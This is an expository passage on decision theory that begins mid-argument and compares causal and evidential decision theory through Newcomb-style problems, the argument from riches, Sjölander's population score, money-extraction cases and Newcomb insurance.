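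CDT loses more than EDT if an agent has no p, because an agent who accepts R then has no q either. In Newcomb's problem she can still argue that two-boxing pays $1,000 more for every value of q. In Death in Damascus neither act dominates, so she has no basis for a choice. She could restore q by giving up R while she deliberates. Ramsey held a similar view, that for the agent herself a present choice is irrelevant to any past event. But EDT would then also recommend two-boxing, so Newcomb's problem would no longer divide the two theories.

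The deliberation models of Skyrms and Huttegger require act probabilities, because the agent's inclination is one of their variables. Models in which a predictor reads the agent's policy would still work if she couldn't assign probabilities to her own acts, because she chooses the probability p and doesn't have to estimate it.

A satisfactory causal rule for unstable problems might settle the question. More arguments about betting are unlikely to, because both sides can agree that acts under deliberation have no ordinary betting rates. If the causal rule never used the agent's inclination, Spohn would be right that act probabilities have no role in choice. If someone proved that every acceptable causal rule must use her inclination, causal decision theorists would need act probabilities, and Savage's framework could not express their theory. EDT already recommends staying in Damascus without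 using f, so the proof would matter only to those who reject EDT's advice.

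## How to measure whether a decision theory does well

Each theory's advice is best by its own formula, so comparing the theories requires a standard independent of both. Money is the obvious candidate, because it is all the agent cares about.

### The argument from riches

If many people play and R = 0.99, one-boxers will leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him with the question that became his paper's title, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a more careful version of the argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option, since everyone can see in advance that one-boxing pays more on average.

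The average return on one-boxing is its expected utility under EDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, therefore objects that saying rational people maximise this average already assumes EDT. He thinks the argument for one-boxing works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers get richer supposedly because they choose well.

Lewis, a causalist, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing from their boxes when they chose. He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, call this reply the standard answer but reject it.

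Wells supports the reply with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Eye colour explains why a blue-eyed one-boxer gets rich and a green-eyed two-boxer doesn't. If Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan, some neural property that one-boxers tend to have plays the same role. The comparison isn't exact. A player in Wells's game knows her eye colour before she chooses, so even EDT recommends two-boxing, whereas in Newcomb's problem her choice is evidence of what the scan showed.

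Lewis considered whether evidentialists must admit that a predictor could enrich the irrational. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers will almost certainly find the million, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. The story is therefore contradictory. Evidentialists can never expect a large reward for a choice they consider irrational, so they can consistently reject the causalist's explanation. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate.

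### Contests that evidentialists lose

Wells thinks that wealth is a fair test if everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructs a game where EDT's followers still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, and she can either take it for free or pointlessly pay $3,000. A predictor has already forecast whether she will pay the $3,000 and set a light. He turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expected her not to pay, and off if it holds the bill and he expected her to pay. Otherwise he set it by tossing a coin. She can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

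With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these values for the final choice, before any fee for not looking.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on, paying is evidence that the box holds the cheque. If it is off, paying at least leaves some chance of the cheque. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay $3,000 whatever she sees. She knows this in advance, so she pays $2,000 not to look and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist given the same chances by the coin looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average.

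One defence is that the evidentialist would do just as well if she could commit to taking the box for nothing. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit either, and still does better. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two players don't face the same choice about the light, because each knows which theory she will follow afterwards. Weatherson answers that the players also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where one expects a full box and the other an empty one. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, the original argument from riches is unfair too.

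Weatherson's own game avoids Ahmed's objection. A fair coin is tossed, only the agent sees how it lands, and she says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, she gets 40 or 400 for saying "up", depending on the demon's guess, and nothing for saying "down". Every theory therefore recommends "up". If it landed tails, her expected payoffs are as follows.

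| | Demon expected "up" on tails | Demon expected "down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "down" | 22 | 44 |

EDT recommends "down" because 44 is more than 34. That choice reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and the agent gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow defends recommends "up" because the "up" row adds up to 74 and the "down" row to 66. The demon then learns nothing about the coin, and the agent gets an average of 127.

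But this result depends on the prize of 400. If that prize were below 60, EDT's followers would do better. The prize is available only on heads, where the theories agree, so it doesn't affect the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use the argument from riches, but he doesn't claim that his game refutes EDT.

In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow develops a different standard, the wealth that a person's choices create. If R = 0.9, one-boxers are offered an average of $901,000 and take $900,000, so they waste $1,000. Two-boxers are offered an average of $101,000 and take it all. This standard treats the million as an inheritance, which is how causalists see it, so it is no more neutral than average wealth. It can also favour a choice that leaves people poorer on average. For example, one envelope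 might contain $20, and another $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take the $20 and nothing otherwise. At the same accuracy, people who take the $20 pass up an average of $90, so they waste $70. People who take the other envelope get an average of $10 and pass up $20, so they waste $10, and the standard favours their choice.

### Sjölander's score

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. His definition uses a structural equation model of a whole population. Each person corresponds to one setting of the model's random terms. The model includes a variable D for the decision theory a person follows and another variable for her beliefs. The score of a theory d is

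score(d) = E[U | do(D = d)],

the average utility if an intervention made everyone follow d. Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who is deciding which theory to promote through education or regulation.

Sjölander compares three theories. His version of EDT recommends the act whose performers have the highest average utility. His version of CDT recommends the act that would produce the highest average utility if everyone performed it. He adds personal decision theory (PDT), which recommends the act that would give the agent herself the highest utility.

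His theorems rest on two assumptions:

- Correct beliefs: people who follow a theory have correct beliefs about the quantities it uses. Followers of EDT and CDT know the relevant population averages, and a follower of PDT knows exactly what each act would yield for her.
- No side effects: a person's theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to perform. This would fail if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

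Theorem 1 assumes only that the agents' beliefs are correct. Under this assumption, any two followers of EDT perform the same act, as do any two followers of CDT, because they consult the same averages.

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that there are no side effects. CDT then scores at least as high as EDT or any other theory that leads everyone to perform the same act. Without side effects, such a theory's score is the average utility that would result if everyone performed its act, and CDT selects the act with the highest average.

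By Theorem 3, PDT scores at least as high as any other theory under both assumptions. Each agent who follows PDT gets the most that any of her acts would yield, so no other assignment of acts could raise the average.

Suppose smoking would give 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while not smoking would give the 60% a utility of 0 and the rest 1. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed PDT, each person would do what suited her and the average would be 1.

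Theorem 3 is less impressive than it sounds, because PDT's followers have far more information. A CDT follower who knew exactly what each act would yield for her would make the same choice. Philosophers usually let a causal decision theorist use everything she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them already understand CDT in the personal way. The assumption of correct beliefs is also awkward for EDT, which uses averages over the actual population. If everyone followed EDT, they would all perform the same act, and there would be no average for the other act. Sjölander admits a "touch of circularity" here, but replies that the belief comes first and causes the act.

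### The score in Newcomb's problem

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases his prediction on background factors such as age and education, and may also detect signs of the person's decision theory, perhaps in her eye movements or brain activity. Her act doesn't affect his prediction, and the payoffs are the usual ones.

The assumption of no side effects fails in Newcomb's problem. Suppose we hold a person's act fixed at two-boxing and change her theory from CDT to EDT. The predictor may then fill the opaque box because it expects her to one-box, which changes her payoff even though her act is the same. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore don't apply, and we have to calculate the scores directly.

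Let c be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability that he expects it if everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT two-box. Followers of EDT one-box, provided that the predictor is accurate enough in the actual population. Then

score(CDT) = T + M(1 − c)

score(EDT) = M(1 − e)

score(CDT) − score(EDT) = T − M(c − e).

CDT has the higher score exactly when

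c − e < T/M = 0.001.

In words, adopting CDT instead of EDT must raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than one in a thousand.

| c | e | Score of CDT | Score of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.689 | 0.689 | $312,000 | $311,000 |

The last row shows that the score can favour CDT even when one-boxers end up much richer on average than two-boxers. It comes from Neal's group-based predictor, who is 77% accurate. If teaching people a theory doesn't change their group, it doesn't change his predictions either, so he fills 31.1% of the boxes under both theories and CDT scores $1,000 more.

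It also matters when people are taught EDT. If the predictor gathered his statistics after everyone had learned it, he would expect everyone to one-box, so he would fill every box. Sjölander's model can't represent this because it assumes that people don't affect one another.

PDT also recommends two-boxing, since a follower who knows what is in the box still gets $1,000 more by taking both. Sjölander assumes that theories with the same advice lead to the same predictions, so PDT and CDT have the same score. He also considers theories that recommend two-boxing with some probability t. If h(t) is the resulting chance of a two-boxing prediction, the score is

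tT + M(1 − h(t)).

If h always rises more slowly than 0.001 per unit of t, the best theory always two-boxes, and if it always rises faster, the best theory always one-boxes. Otherwise, Sjölander looks for the value of t at which the slope of h is exactly 0.001. For Neal's majority vote among three simulations, t is about 1 in 6,000. But this method finds the best theory only if the slope is increasing at that point. If the predictor instead ran two simulations and expected two-boxing when either of them two-boxed, the method would give t = 0.9995, which scores $999.75, the lowest score of any t.

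### Advice on what to become

The score is a causal measure because it depends on what would happen if someone intervened on people's theories. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept every figure in the table. If she could choose her theory before the prediction, she would choose EDT whenever c − e was above 0.001, for the same reason she would pay to commit herself to one-boxing.

Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, however, adopting a new theory can't change what he found when he examined the two-boxer. She can say that two-boxing is now rational even though she would be richer had she been a different kind of person. To use the score against her, a critic needs the premise that an act is rational only if the best theory to adopt would recommend it. Functional decision theory comes close to building this premise into its rule of choice, but causalists reject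 the premise.

The best theory to adopt also depends on which predictors people are likely to meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that any theory can do badly if someone rewards people just for following a different one. They therefore look for a more telling failure, in which an agent loses money even though she could have walked away without losing any.

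### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

In their main example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy, and his predictions are right with probability 0.75. Whichever box she buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so she loses an average of

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

EDT recommends buying neither box. CDT, as Oesterheld and Conitzer apply it, uses the buyer's probabilities before she takes her own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. She expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so she buys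 it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

A follow-up offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, after the seller has made his prediction, he offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows she would otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT she should pay. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and many philosophers regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

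The buyer's loss is harder to excuse than the two-boxer's poverty in Newcomb's problem, because the million was never available to the two-boxer. The seller also needs very little skill at prediction. If he is right 51% of the time, a prize of $2.02 is enough to attract the buyer, and the seller still makes a profit on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several responses open to causalists. If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, she gains on average, but he could empty both boxes whenever he sees her toss one. She could follow whatever plan she would have committed to the day before, which avoids the certain loss but not the loss in the single sale. Or she could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its worst case. She would then buy nothing, because each box might well be empty, and she would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. They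 treat this as a substantial change to CDT, and they think the example refutes CDT in its usual form.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the buyer should use her probabilities at the moment of choice. If she is about to buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is about to buy neither, both look attractive. No option is stable, so she should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee which box she will end up choosing, she finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average, while EDT's followers gain nothing. If he can foresee it, this version of CDT has no stable recommendation, so it no longer recommends buying a box but doesn't clearly recommend against it either.

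Schwarz also discusses a case of Gallow's in which this repair doesn't help. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100, which she would have to pay, in the remaining one. If she is about to keep her box, she expects it to be empty and the next one to hold $100. If she is about to exchange it, she expects it to hold the bill and the next one to be empty. In both cases, exchanging looks better by $40 after the $60 fee.

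Exchanging is therefore stable under CDT, and it always costs her $60 if the predictor never errs. An EDT follower keeps her box and loses nothing. Schwarz answers that the game favours EDT's followers, since the predictor ensures that they start with an empty box and CDT's followers start with a bill. This repeats the causalist reply to the argument from riches, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejected that reply.

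### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem challenges the two-boxer's argument that a one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before the box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are as follows.

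| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose R = 0.8. At the second stage, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5 and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so both theories recommend "right". An agent who foresees this can work backwards to her choice of boxes. Under CDT, she should one-box if she thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor expected one-boxing, and two-box if less than 50%.

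Either way, another plan would have paid her $50 more, whatever the prediction was. "Two-box, bet wrong" beats "one-box, bet right", and "one-box, bet wrong" beats "two-box, bet right". Both of the better plans bet "wrong", but once she has chosen her boxes, CDT recommends betting "right". Ahmed acknowledges that EDT's followers could also have done better, since EDT recommends one-boxing and betting "right". But he argues that causalists can't hold this against EDT in Newcomb's problem if their own theory has the same fault.

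Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* argues that an agent should make the most of what she controls now. When she chooses the boxes, she doesn't control her later bet, and when she bets, she can no longer change her choice of boxes. Similarly, two people who both defect in a Prisoners' Dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought that about alone. This preserves the two-boxer's argument for single choices. The drawback is that CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes her two choices together or one after the other, even if she learns nothing in between.

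Neal argues that the problem can't arise without fantastic technology. He considers a participant who uses CDT to compare whole plans. She rejects both plans that bet "right", which leaves one-boxing and two-boxing. One-boxing pays a certain $75, and two-boxing pays an expected 200q − 25 dollars, where q is her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. The two are equal when q is 0.5. If she leans towards two-boxing, q falls and one-boxing looks better, but if she then leans towards one-boxing, q rises and two-boxing looks better.

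Neal imagines how the chooser might finally decide if she had a display showing her current choice, a button that switches it and a hidden deadline. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on the exact timing of her presses, and a stray thought about dinner could change that timing. No one can predict her final choice from group statistics. If her choice is independent of the prediction and q is 0.5, the prediction is right half the time, and betting that it is right loses $25 on average.

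Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation might predict the participant's choice, in which case she may herself be the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she is, and expects her other copy to one-box and bet "right". If she does the same, the real participant gets $125. If she two-boxes and bets "wrong", the real participant gets $175 if she is the real one but loses $75 if she is the simulation, for an average of $50. CDT then agrees with EDT, and no other plan is better in every case. But Neal doubts that any simulation could be accurate enough to predict such an unstable decision.

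His argument is less effective against an agent who works backwards from the bet. If she leans towards one-boxing, q rises and one-boxing looks even better, which strengthens her first inclination. Neal objects that a first inclination shouldn't decide her choice, since it may rest on very little thought. But an ordinary predictor might be able to foresee that inclination, and then a causalist has to fall back on Schwarz's answer.
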